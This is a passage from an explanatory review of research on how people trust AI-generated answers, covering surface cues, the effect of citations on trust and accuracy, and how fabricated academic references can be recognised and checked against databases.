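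Sources raised participants' agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. All of these sources were real and relevant, and participants who opened them were looking up the answer. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked on a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click and 19.5% for those who had none. Participants chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect how careful they were. Clicking was uncommon, and 189 of the 308 participants never did it.

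Contradictions were the only feature of the text itself that reduced overreliance. One response from Theta put more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Another ranked skin above the lungs in percentage of water, then listed skin at 64% and the lungs at 83%. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Some of this difference may be due to the questions, because the researchers did not plant the contradictions and they occurred on only three questions.

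Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did, so contradiction as a cue had perfect precision in this small set but poor recall. The rate of contradiction could differ in ordinary use, because the researchers obtained the false explanations by asking ChatGPT to justify a wrong answer. Most participants who saw a contradiction still gave Theta's answer, even though the contradictions were short and needed no specialist knowledge to notice.

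### The same errors in a chat window

Anderl and colleagues tested whether people notice errors less readily when a chatbot seems to be talking to them. In two experiments, 556 and 666 participants rated the credibility of short texts on subjects such as appendicitis and the Titanic. The wording was the same for everyone, but some participants read it as a static encyclopedia entry, some watched a chatbot type it out and some heard a voice assistant read it. Half of the texts contained two to four planted errors, including contradictions such as advice to make loud noises near a wolf so that it would not notice you.

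The researchers measured participants' discernment, the difference between their ratings of accurate and inaccurate texts. Discernment was lower for the voice assistant than for the encyclopedia in both experiments. The evidence is weaker for the chatbot, where discernment was significantly lower than for the encyclopedia in the second experiment (*p* = 0.029) but not in the first (*p* = 0.212). Brand names made no significant difference. Participants rated encyclopedias in general as more trustworthy than chatbots, so any extra credence they gave the chatbot's errors contradicted their stated opinion.

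Ease of reading cannot explain the chatbot result, because participants found the chat and encyclopedia texts about equally easy to process. They had a stronger sense of interacting with an intelligent being in the chat (3.53 out of 7, compared with 2.56 for the encyclopedia text, in the second experiment). That sense was associated with higher credibility ratings, but the researchers did not vary it separately, so they could not establish that it caused them.

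Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, found a similar pattern with four health claims and 405 participants. Participants rated the credibility of false claims at 2.17 out of 5 when presented as an online article and 2.56 when presented as a ChatGPT conversation. They rated true claims about the same in both formats. But false claims scored even higher as forum posts, at 2.83, so the effect is not specific to AI. The formats differed in more than conversational style, since the article had a photograph and the forum post had a username that suggested medical expertise.

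### Telling legitimate news from fake

People have long been suspicious of news, but participants in *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) could not reliably tell whether a person or a machine had written it. They used a website called JudgeGPT to rate news fragments on two separate scales, one for human or machine authorship and one for whether the fragment was legitimate or fake. Across 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants, human and machine texts received nearly the same range of legitimacy ratings.

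Neither result shows how well participants could tell legitimate news from fake, and the paper gives no overall success rate for that. It reports that people who said they were familiar with fake news judged legitimacy more accurately (a correlation of 0.29). In a follow-up by the same team, *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants identified fake news correctly 71.2% of the time in their first ten judgments and 60.9% in judgments 21 to 30, while their accuracy on authorship stayed at about 56%. The team suggests fatigue as the cause, but the analysis pooled all participants, so the drop may partly reflect differences between those who stopped early and those who continued.

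There are other reasons to be cautious about the original study. About 98% of its fragments were machine-written, which leaves little human text for comparison. Its counts also conflict. If every participant judged at least five fragments, as the paper states, 1,054 people would have made at least 5,270 judgments. An important result changed between versions. Loth, Kappes and Pahl's *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), based on 918 judgments, found that GPT-4's text seemed far more human than any other model's, but in the larger dataset all six models scored about the same.

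The study also provides little evidence about accidental fabrication, because Loth and colleagues checked the machine-written texts for factual consistency. They wanted to measure reactions to style separately from the detection of hallucinations.

### Popular advice on spotting inventions

Advice for the public often lists verbal signs that a claim is invented. LLRX's *How to Spot AI Hallucinations Like a Reference Librarian* tells readers to be suspicious of oddly exact percentages, implausibly broad surveys, recent studies of long-term trends, and studies that fit an argument too conveniently. It gives examples of these signs but does not report testing them.

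Genuine research can show several of the same signs. LLRX gives "78.3% of remote workers" as an example of a suspiciously exact figure, but ordinary samples often produce such figures. In the Theta experiment, agreement in two of the eight conditions was 78.2%, or 241 of 308 people. A 2024 study can cover the past decade without having begun in 2014, because researchers can analyse existing records. LLRX also gives a survey of 50,000 professionals as a warning sign, but Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) with more than 190,000 participants. These cases show that the signs can mislead, but not how often. To measure how well the signs separate genuine claims from invented ones, researchers would have to count them in comparable sets of each.

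*Wrong with Confidence* classified answers by how assertive they were. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers were assertive, so a reader who distrusted only assertive wording would have missed nearly all the errors. A reader might also suspect that words such as "famously", which present a claim as common knowledge, stand in for evidence, but the paper did not test that word.

Excessive neatness is harder to define. If it means that an explanation is fully consistent, the Theta responses provide a small test. All 12 explanations of right answers were free of contradictions, as were nine of the 12 explanations of wrong answers. In this set, consistent explanations accompanied right answers slightly more often than wrong ones, the opposite of what one would expect from the advice.

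## Citations as a reason to trust an answer

Missing sources are among the warning signs that people report, so citations make an answer more appealing, and many chatbots and AI search engines now supply them. The presence of citations is a surface cue, because a reader can see it without opening any of them. Opening them and reading the pages is lookup. Readers can easily confuse the two, because a link looks the same whether or not anyone has checked it.

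### How a citation can replace checking

When a person cites a source, readers have some reason to trust the claim even if they don't check it. The citation makes a false claim easier to expose, and few authors want to be caught making one. A language model has no reputation to protect, but readers may trust its citations for the same reason.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) starts from the philosopher Annette Baier's view that trusting someone means monitoring them less. A customer who trusts a mechanic, for example, doesn't supervise the repair. Citations let readers check an answer, and Ding and colleagues expected that being able to check would itself raise trust, while the readers who did check would be those who doubted the answer. They also draw on social proof, the tendency to take other people's endorsement as evidence, since a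 link suggests that someone else supports the answer.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight AI users. One said that a link made it seem as if "they actually went in and did research". Another said she would click on a source, but probably not if she was in a rush. If a link reassures someone who would otherwise have looked the claim up, it makes them less likely to catch an error.

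### Relevant and random citations

Ding and colleagues tested how citations affect people's trust in an answer. Each of the 303 participants asked a website ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The website returned ChatGPT answers, cut to three sentences, with zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a small numeral that showed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over it. In the relevant condition, the addresses came from a Google search for the text of the answer. In the random condition, they came from searches for earlier participants' answers.

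Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random, but their evidence is thin. In their results, random citations raised trust by only about 0.13 points compared with no citations. Based on the published standard errors, the margin of error is roughly 0.2 points either way, and it would be wider if the analysis accounted for each participant rating ten answers.

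The gap between relevant and random citations is also puzzling, because participants who never moved the mouse over a numeral saw the same thing in both conditions. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), too few to explain the whole gap. Some of the gap probably comes from differences between the groups or the questions they happened to ask.

Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. When they checked a random citation, average trust was 7.55, statistically indistinguishable from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Checking may not have caused the lower ratings, because people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check. Checking a random citation didn't noticeably lower participants' trust in later answers.

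### Broken links in search answers

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found a smaller effect in a much larger experiment. They showed answers to nine search queries, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation, to 4,927 people in the United States. The answers came from the feature that Google now calls AI Overviews, which puts a generated summary above the search results. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable references, and another group of 814 saw the same text without references.

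Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score. References raised this score by 0.091 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.121 points. Both effects are statistically clear but small. The effect on trust is about 1.5% of the scale's range, compared with 4.4% for relevant citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment. Highlighting the model's uncertainty in colour had a larger effect, lowering trust by 0.157 points.

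Li and Aral also altered seven of the answers by replacing one reference in each, using a broken link in five and an irrelevant page in two. Each participant in the reference group saw some answers with the replacement and some without. The replacement lowered trust by 0.021 points, which is not statistically significant. For broken links, the data rule out a drop large enough to cancel the benefit of having references. The estimate for irrelevant pages, −0.009 with a standard error of 0.066, is too imprecise to rule out such a drop. Replacing only one reference per answer was also a mild test.

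They left the other two answers unchanged because Google's originals already contained errors. The answer about government policy to fight inflation included measures against deflation, such as higher spending and tax cuts, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Even so, this was one of only three queries out of nine for which references significantly raised trust in the answer.

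Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with source icons or a statement of confidence. These slightly changed participants' first impressions, but the effects disappeared after participants found out whether the answer was right.

### More citations, more votes

People also prefer answers with more citations when they ask their own questions and choose between two models' answers. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where users asked two anonymous models with web search the same question and could vote for the better answer. In seven weeks, they collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes on 13 models.

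They analysed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength *s* and estimates the odds that A beats B. With citations included, it is

log odds that A wins = *s*ₐ − *s*ᵦ + *β* × *d*

where *d* is the normalised difference in the number of citations and *β* is the weight that voters gave it. The estimate for *β* was 0.209. If two models are equally strong, an advantage of one unit in *d* raises A's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. The equivalent coefficient for length was 0.334. Since longer answers have room for more citations, part of the citation effect may really be a preference for length.

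Miroyan and colleagues also had a Gemini model compare each claim in about 800 conversations with the page cited for it. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that users don't distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones.

This is weaker evidence about trust than a randomised experiment would provide. Users voted for the answer they preferred, which may not have been the one they thought more accurate, and a model that cites many pages may also have searched more thoroughly. The effect was largest for requests for analysis and not significant for requests for guidance, such as help with debugging.

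### How often people check

Browsing records are the best evidence of how people ordinarily behave. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Participants clicked a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview.

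The 1% figure may miss some clicks because the researchers counted only the first three sources in each AI Overview and collected the overviews in April, by which time some could have changed. Many searches are also too trivial to need checking. Still, on most visits readers didn't click the citations, so the citations could influence them only by appearing on the page.

Participants in experiments check citations more often, perhaps because judging the answer is their task. In Ding and colleagues' study, 42% of those who saw citations checked at least one. The rate was 24 of 96 people with one citation per answer and 59 of 101 with five. The study counted a check whenever the mouse passed over a citation numeral, which revealed the source's address but not the page, and this is easier to do by accident with five numerals. Clicking is a stricter measure, and most participants in the Theta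 experiment never clicked on a source.

In Li and Aral's experiment, references added about one click for every three answers and six seconds of reading time per answer. The click count includes clicks anywhere on the page, not just on references. Both increases shrank as participants worked through the nine queries. The researchers also tested whether participants noticed a bad link in the first answer, where they spent the most time, and found no evidence that they did.

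People describe themselves as more careful than the browsing records suggest. In a survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI at least monthly, Warren and colleagues found that 95% said they verified answers some of the time, and reviewing the sources provided was one of the most common methods. Only 14 people said they always verified. These reports can be consistent with the browsing records, since someone who opens one source in a hundred does verify some of the time.

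### Whether cited answers are more accurate

The evidence that readers can trust a cited answer without opening its sources is weak. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on news questions and told them to cite their sources. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in only 84.7% of its answers, the lowest rate of the six, but was right 93.7% of the time. The rank correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31, which could easily be chance with only six models. A comparison between models also can't show whether a particular model is more accurate when it cites a source.

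Citations do little to distinguish answers when nearly all answers have them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that 91% of 3,481 AI Overviews on medical questions cited at least one source, with an average of 8.5 sources among those that did. Overviews without citations tended to answer longer, more complex and riskier questions. Missing citations may therefore be a better indicator of the type of question than of the quality of the answer.

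The cited page may also fail to support the claim. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Verified Misguidance* that 30.6% of citations from models with web search distorted their sources. Checking only that the page exists would not catch these distortions.

The content of the cited text can be much more informative. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and shows passages from guidelines and textbooks. For each of 192 questions, three physicians judged whether the passages supported CORA's answer. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a majority found at least one supporting passage, and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

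These percentages imply that CORA gave 24 wrong answers and 168 right ones, and that the physicians found no supporting passage for 13 of the wrong answers and 25 of the right ones. As a test for errors, lack of support therefore has a recall of 54%, a precision of 34% and an AUROC of about 0.70. It is a useful cue, but only for someone who reads the passages and has the training to judge them.

### When sources improve accuracy

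A citation improves a reader's accuracy only if the reader checks the source and finds something there that distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one. Readers who do this can benefit a lot. The link saves them from searching for a relevant page, which may take less than a minute to read.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested how people rate answers when the evidence is hard to miss. For each of 54 questions from TruthfulQA, they had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 write a genuine answer, one with a minor error and one with a major error. Each of the 560 participants rated the accuracy of nine answers, three of each kind, from 1 to 5. The control group saw only the question and answer. A second group also saw the top three Google results for the question. A third had to run a Google search and upload a screenshot of the results.

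| Average accuracy rating | Genuine answer | Minor error | Major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results shown beside the answer | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Participant runs the search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search result significantly lowered the ratings of false answers. The rating gap between genuine answers and those with minor errors grew from 0.32 points to 0.62 when participants saw search results and 0.74 when they searched for themselves. For major errors, it grew from 0.97 to 1.34 and 1.53. Only participants who ran the search rated genuine answers higher than the control group did. Minor errors remained hard to spot, and every group rated answers containing them above the midpoint of the scale.

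Sources made people better judges in Nahar and colleagues' study, whereas in Ding and colleagues' experiment they mainly raised trust. Part of the reason may be that Nahar and colleagues showed participants the text of the search results or made them fetch it, so nobody had to decide whether to check. They also searched for the question, which can return pages that contradict a false answer. Ding and colleagues searched for the answer, and a search for a false answer is likely to return pages that resemble it. About 91% of the search results in Nahar and colleagues' study included a correct answer, and they note that the benefit might not hold with poorer results.

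Developers have a reason to be wary of making checks this easy, because it can lower users' ratings of the model. Participants rated the model's overall quality at 3.55 out of 5 without search results, 3.34 when they saw search results, and 3.33 when they searched.

Sources help more when they are quick to read. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers using a full document, passages a search tool retrieved from it, or a model's explanation of whether the answer had support. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document, and about as accurately. The explanations were also quick to use, but participants relied on them too much and became less accurate. Warren and colleagues' interviewees also preferred excerpts to bare links.

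Reading the source isn't always enough. Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians answer questions alone, then see CORA's answers and rate every cited passage before deciding whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but we can't tell how much of the gain came from the citations, because no group saw CORA's answers without them. The table covers the cases in which the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

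| | Physician found a supporting passage | Physician found none |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA was wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

A passage that seemed to support CORA's answer made physicians more likely to correct their own mistakes, but also more likely to abandon a right answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians sometimes mistook a passage about the right disease or drug for evidence that the answer was correct. There were few cases of wrong advice. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to believe it may have read them more generously.

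## What the form of a reference reveals

Readers who never open a cited source may still look at the reference. An academic reference names the authors, the title, the venue (the journal or conference that published the work) and the year, and often the page numbers. Many also include a DOI, a permanent identifier that a publisher registers and that should lead to the work online. A reader might hope to recognise an invented reference by a fault in one of these fields.

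*The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) gives an AI-generated example that shows why fabricated references are hard to detect from their form. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* (2022), pages 351 to 378. Schleider has published research on such interventions for teenagers and has written papers with the other two. Some of the words in the title appear in the titles of their real papers. The volume fits the year, the pages fit the volume, and the DOI begins like others from the journal. But the DOI leads nowhere, and the article does not exist. A reader who knows the field might find this reference more convincing than one who doesn't, because the names and the topic belong together.

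### Faults in each field

*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 fabricated references with a comment on each. Their company, GPTZero, sells software that checks references. They ran it on 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and staff also checked the 100 references by hand. For comparison, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, examined 828 references from computing-education papers. The author lists in these references seemed to disagree with the publisher's records, but most of the references were genuine.

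The most obvious faults are in the author field. Two entries in GPTZero's list credit "Firstname Lastname", one credits "Author Song and AnotherAuthor Zhang", and two credit a Smith and a Doe. Even a placeholder doesn't prove that the cited work is imaginary, since Shmatko and colleagues found real papers that the two "Firstname Lastname" entries may have been meant to cite.

Smaller faults in the author field are weak evidence of fabrication. In 229 of Denny and colleagues' 828 references, the printed entry was right and the publisher's data were wrong, and another 188 were acceptable variants. A further 225 had errors in the author list, mostly missing names. One entry for a brain-imaging study left out the second and third of its six authors. Clumsy versions of "et al." appear in both real and fabricated references. Seven of the fabricated references GPTZero reported contain "and et al.",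 while Denny and colleagues found variants such as "and al" in 14 references and did not treat them as signs of fabrication.

To notice author names that look normal but are wrong, a reader has to know who wrote the work. The supposed author is in the best position to notice. Naddaf and Quill report that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac received an alert that a dentistry paper had cited him, but he did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference listed the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint.

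Titles are less useful than author names for spotting a fabricated reference. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, compared GPTZero's 100 fabrications with the closest records in a scholarly database. Average similarity, out of 100, was 62 for titles and 8 for authors. The researchers chose the closest record mainly by title, which exaggerates the contrast. Still, many of the false titles were close to real ones, so a title that sounds right for the field is weak evidence that the reference is real.

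The venue is easier still for a model to get right, because each field has a limited number of journals and conferences, and their names recur constantly in training text. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, which found that fabricated references from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 always named real journals. GPTZero's list includes a few invented venues, such as the "International Journal of Financial Technology", but that name follows the usual pattern, and a reader from another field would have no reason to doubt it.

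A recent publication year is a useful warning sign in a reference list written by a chatbot. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references. The models fabricated 74.1% of the recent ones and 55.0% of the seminal ones, and all ten did worse on recent work. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that 98.75% of the references dated 2025 were fabricated, presumably because the models had seen little work from that year. But people also cite recent papers, so a recent year is much weaker evidence of fabrication when the origin of the list is unknown.

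A wrong year is ambiguous too, because people made such mistakes long before chatbots, and chatbots make them when citing real works. The University of Michigan Library's *Fake It ‘Til You Make It* describes 456 references that chatbots supplied for chemistry essays. The chatbots fabricated at least one element in 47% of them, typically the year, issue or volume.

Page numbers can look artificial. Four entries in GPTZero's list begin on page 1234, 2345 or 4567. Such numbers are only a reason to check, because a genuine article can begin on page 1234 of a long volume. Denny and colleagues used a stronger test. One of their fabricated references gave pages 974 to 980 of a 2023 conference volume in which no paper begins on page 974. This test is a form of lookup, because a reader needs the volume's table of contents to apply it.

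Identifiers are the most falsely reassuring part of a reference. Three entries in GPTZero's list have visibly unfinished identifiers ending in "XXXX". Another 16 have complete identifiers from arXiv, a repository of preprints, and Shmatko and colleagues' comments indicate that at least 13 of these lead to a different paper. arXiv numbers its papers consecutively within each month, so an invented number will often belong to a real paper. A reader who clicks the link and sees a paper may conclude that the reference is sound.

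A link doesn't show that a reference is real either. In Walters and Wilder's study, 18% of the fabricated references had links, compared with 5% of the real ones. Works with faulty identifiers may still exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites a 2024 study of medical references from chatbots in which only 16 to 20% of the DOIs for real works were correct.

### Chimeric references

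Many fabricated references combine true and false details. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) calls these chimeric references. Each part is plausible, and some parts come from real publications, but together they describe a publication that does not exist. One of İlter's examples, from a published survey of language-model research, distorts a real paper about a method called REPE.

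| Field | Fabricated entry | Real paper |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment for Multilingual Intent Detection and Slot Filling" | "Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners", with a subtitle that mentions the same two levels of alignment |
| Authors | Zhang, Chen and Zhao | Zhu, Cheng, Chen, Zhuang, Huang and Zou |
| Venue | EMNLP 2024, main proceedings | ACL 2024, short papers |
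| DOI | Correct form and prefix, wrong work | A different DOI |

The method's name, the subject and the year are correct. The title is made up, but it describes the work reasonably well and is arguably clearer than the real one. The author list is wrong, although the surname Chen also appears in the real list. The venue is a real conference in the same field, but the paper did not appear there.

The DOI looked right because DOIs follow a pattern. Each has a prefix identifying the organisation that registered it, then a suffix chosen by that organisation. The Association for Computational Linguistics uses the prefix 10.18653, and its suffixes usually contain the year, the conference's abbreviation and the paper's number. The association publishes the proceedings of both EMNLP and ACL, so the same prefix fits the false venue and the real one. A model trained on many of these DOIs could construct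 a plausible one without any record of the paper.

Other chimeric references have a correct identifier. İlter found a reference to Self-Refine, a method by which a model revises its own answers, that had the right arXiv identifier but invented authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title. The link would open the real paper, so the reference would seem correct unless the reader compared its authors and title with those on the page.

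Researchers disagree about how common such mixtures are. Nine of the 13 fabricated references in İlter's audit were chimeric, and 17 of the 30 in Denny and colleagues' audit attached false details to a real title. But Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 fabrications GPTZero had reported by hand and classed 66 as wholly invented and 27 as partly real.

Some of those 66 may have a real source that neither GPTZero nor Ansari recognised. One entry credited Mehdi Azabou and others with a 2022 paper called "Mineclip", and Ansari treated all its details as invented. The researchers who cited it in their NeurIPS paper later told GPTZero that they had meant "Mine your own view", a 2021 paper by Azabou and a different set of colleagues. The fabricated entry kept the first author and one word of the title.

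The form of a chimeric reference also doesn't show who or what produced it. İlter notes that someone writing from memory, or using reference software with faulty data, could make some of the same mistakes. Patterns across a whole list are better evidence. One paper listed the same two invented co-authors on two unrelated entries, and another cited authors with generic names such as "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa". İlter finds independent human mistakes a less plausible explanation for these patterns, but doesn't consider the patterns proof that a model was responsible.

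### Names that models invent repeatedly

Language models asked to invent an expert often choose the same names. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) gave models sets of 30 prompts asking for fictional researchers and other experts. Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez in about two thirds of its responses, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93%. When asked for two experts, Claude Sonnet 4 paired Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen 23% of the time.

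The same names appear where people present invented experts as real. Maiberg (2026) reports in 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* that a company selling supposedly human-written medical research had listed an Elena Vasquez as its founder. The company removed her from its website after he published a story about it.

Brzozowski and Chung also found 1,655 records on Zenodo, a repository where anyone with a free account can obtain a DOI, that were presented as articles from two journals with no entry in the main DOI registry for scholarly publishing. Elena Vasquez was the most frequently listed author, with 77 records. A reference to one of these records would have a working DOI, although the article never appeared in a real journal. However, the DOI's prefix would belong to Zenodo, while the reference would name a journal. That mismatch is a reason to look further,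 but it doesn't prove fabrication, because researchers also put copies of genuine articles on Zenodo.

The names are a poor test for fabricated references. Even among the Zenodo records, Elena Vasquez appears on fewer than 5%. None of the names above appears in GPTZero's list, perhaps because a model asked for a reference on a real topic uses names from that field. Real people also have these names, and the pattern varies between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used Elena Vasquez in only 6% of its responses to prompts asking for a single expert.

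### What expert readers missed

The 100 fabrications GPTZero found came from 53 papers, about 1% of those it scanned. Ansari notes that three to five experts had reviewed each paper. The NeurIPS board said the conference had told reviewers to flag hallucinations (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). The board added that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper, since an author may have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the reference.

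Ansari argues that the fabrications survived because they pass several quick checks at once: the title suits the field, the link works or the names are familiar. This may explain the subtler entries, but not "Firstname Lastname", which anyone who reads it should notice. A simpler explanation is that nobody read those entries closely. In a survey by the *GhostCite* team, 77% of reviewers said they did not thoroughly check references. Authors can also revise a paper after review, so reviewers may never have seen some of the fabrications. The NeurIPS finding is therefore good evidence that peer review does not reliably catch invented references, but weak evidence about how well experts could recognise them if they tried.

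A librarian warned chemistry students at Michigan about invented references and taught them how to verify each one, and checking was part of the assignment. Even so, 49% of their reports contained fabricated references. Some students may not have checked, and others may have been fooled despite checking. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give people a known mixture of real and invented references and ask them to sort it without outside help.

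*GhostCite* gave language models a similar task but let them search online. Thirteen models judged 50 valid and 50 invalid references and averaged 38% accuracy, worse than guessing. The best model reached 56% by calling almost everything invalid. It rejected all 50 invalid references but also 44 of the 50 valid ones, a precision of 53%.

More specific instructions may help. Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, propose three stages for examiners who mark dissertations:

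1. Follow the DOI or link and search for the title, to see whether the work exists.
2. Compare the authors, year, venue and pages with the record found.
3. For the most important references, read the source to see whether it supports the claim.

Ali and Elawady tried the first two stages of their method on 100 references from student dissertations, prompting models to look for each work. They had planted ten non-existent works and ten real works with altered details. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten non-existent works, and Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine, missing one with a title close to that of a real publication. Claude also caught several of the altered entries. The pilot is small, and the method's precision is unknown because Ali and Elawady do not report how many of the 80 genuine references the models wrongly flagged. Although they call the method heuristic, every stage depends on looking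 works up, not on judging whether an entry looks right.

### Which faults justify suspicion

Only about 14 of the 100 fabricated references in GPTZero's list have a fault that an ordinary reader could see. Five have placeholder names, three have unfinished identifiers and four have the suspicious page numbers. One has a garbled phrase in place of an author, and one gives the year as 2024 but has an arXiv identifier from February 2025.

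Software can extract more from the text of a reference. Naser trained a simple classifier on features of the reference, without access to any database, and it separated fabricated from verified references with an AUROC of 0.876. On references from a model it had not seen in training, the AUROC was 0.834. Some labels were wrong, since a web search found that 8 of 75 references labelled as fabricated were real. Still, the result suggests that invented references differ from real ones in ways that are hard to notice one entry at a time.

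Whether such differences justify suspicion depends on where the list came from. A classifier with an AUROC of about 0.83 might flag 70% of fabricated references and 20% of genuine ones. In a chatbot's list where half the references are fabricated, 78% of the flagged entries would be fabricated. In published papers, where İlter found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, about one flagged entry in 200 would be.

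Denny and colleagues' audit ran into the same problem. It began with 464 candidate references that had a wrong author list or a title that a database search could not match. After repeated manual searches, they could confirm only 30 as fabricated, in 14 papers. İlter likewise found 41 real works with faulty identifiers, about three times the number of fabricated references. Missing authors, a wrong year or a dead DOI are therefore good reasons to look up a reference, but poor grounds for accusing anyone of inventing it. Placeholder names and unfinished identifiers justify much stronger suspicion, because they show that nobody completed the entry or checked it against the source.

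The absence of faults is even less informative, since a model can easily fabricate a well-formed reference. One fabricated entry reported by Denny and colleagues has a real title, "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", with the correct venue and DOI. It credits the paper to David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox, who are all prominent in computing education but did not write it.

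## Checking references against databases

The only way to test a well-formed reference is to look it up. Journals and large conferences handle too many references for people to do this by hand, so some researchers and publishers use software that searches scholarly databases for each one. The search provides evidence that the reference alone can't, but the software still compares the text of the reference with the text of a database record to decide whether they describe the same work. It can therefore flag a real reference as fabricated because of a misprint, or accept a fabricated reference as a misprinted version of a real one.

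### How a checker works

İlter's audit of survey papers used the following steps, and most other checkers use some of them.

1. Extract the entry. The software finds the reference list and picks out each entry's title, authors and identifiers.
2. Resolve the identifier. If the entry has a DOI, the software asks the DOI system whether it exists, retrieves the title registered for it and compares that with the cited title. It treats arXiv identifiers similarly, and also tries the title of the paper's first version, because authors sometimes rename preprints.
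3. Search by title. If no identifier confirms the entry, the software searches Crossref, a registry of DOIs, and OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works.
4. Score the similarity. A title that is at least 85% similar to the record's counts as verified, one between 50% and 85% as a partial match, and anything lower as not found.
5. Compare the authors. For entries that are still unverified, the software searches again and compares the surnames of the record's first three authors with the cited ones.

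The similarity score comes from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. A common version is

*similarity* = 1 − *d* / *m*

where *d* is the distance and *m* is the length of the longer string. Take two imaginary titles, "A Survey of Large Language Models for Code" and "A Survey of Large Language Models for Text". Each has 42 characters and they differ by four substitutions, so the similarity is 1 − 4/42, or 90%. A checker with a threshold of 85% would treat them as the same paper. İlter added a rule that every important word in the cited title must have a close counterpart in the record. But the rule covers only words of five or more letters, so it would not separate this pair.

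Each step can pass a fabricated reference or flag a real one. Most of the examples in the table come from İlter's audit. Denny and colleagues found the garbled name in a publisher's data.

| Step | How a genuine reference can fail | How a fabricated one can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the entry | Lost spaces garble the title or DOI | The software misses the entry |
| Resolve the identifier | The publisher displays a DOI that it never registered | The identifier belongs to the real work that the entry distorts |
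| Search by title | The index lacks the work | The index has a record copied from other papers' reference lists |
| Score the similarity | The authors renamed the paper | The invented title closely resembles a real one |
| Compare the authors | The database turns "Chesñevar" into "Ches nevar" | The title has already verified the entry, so nothing compares the authors |

### An audit that overturned its own result

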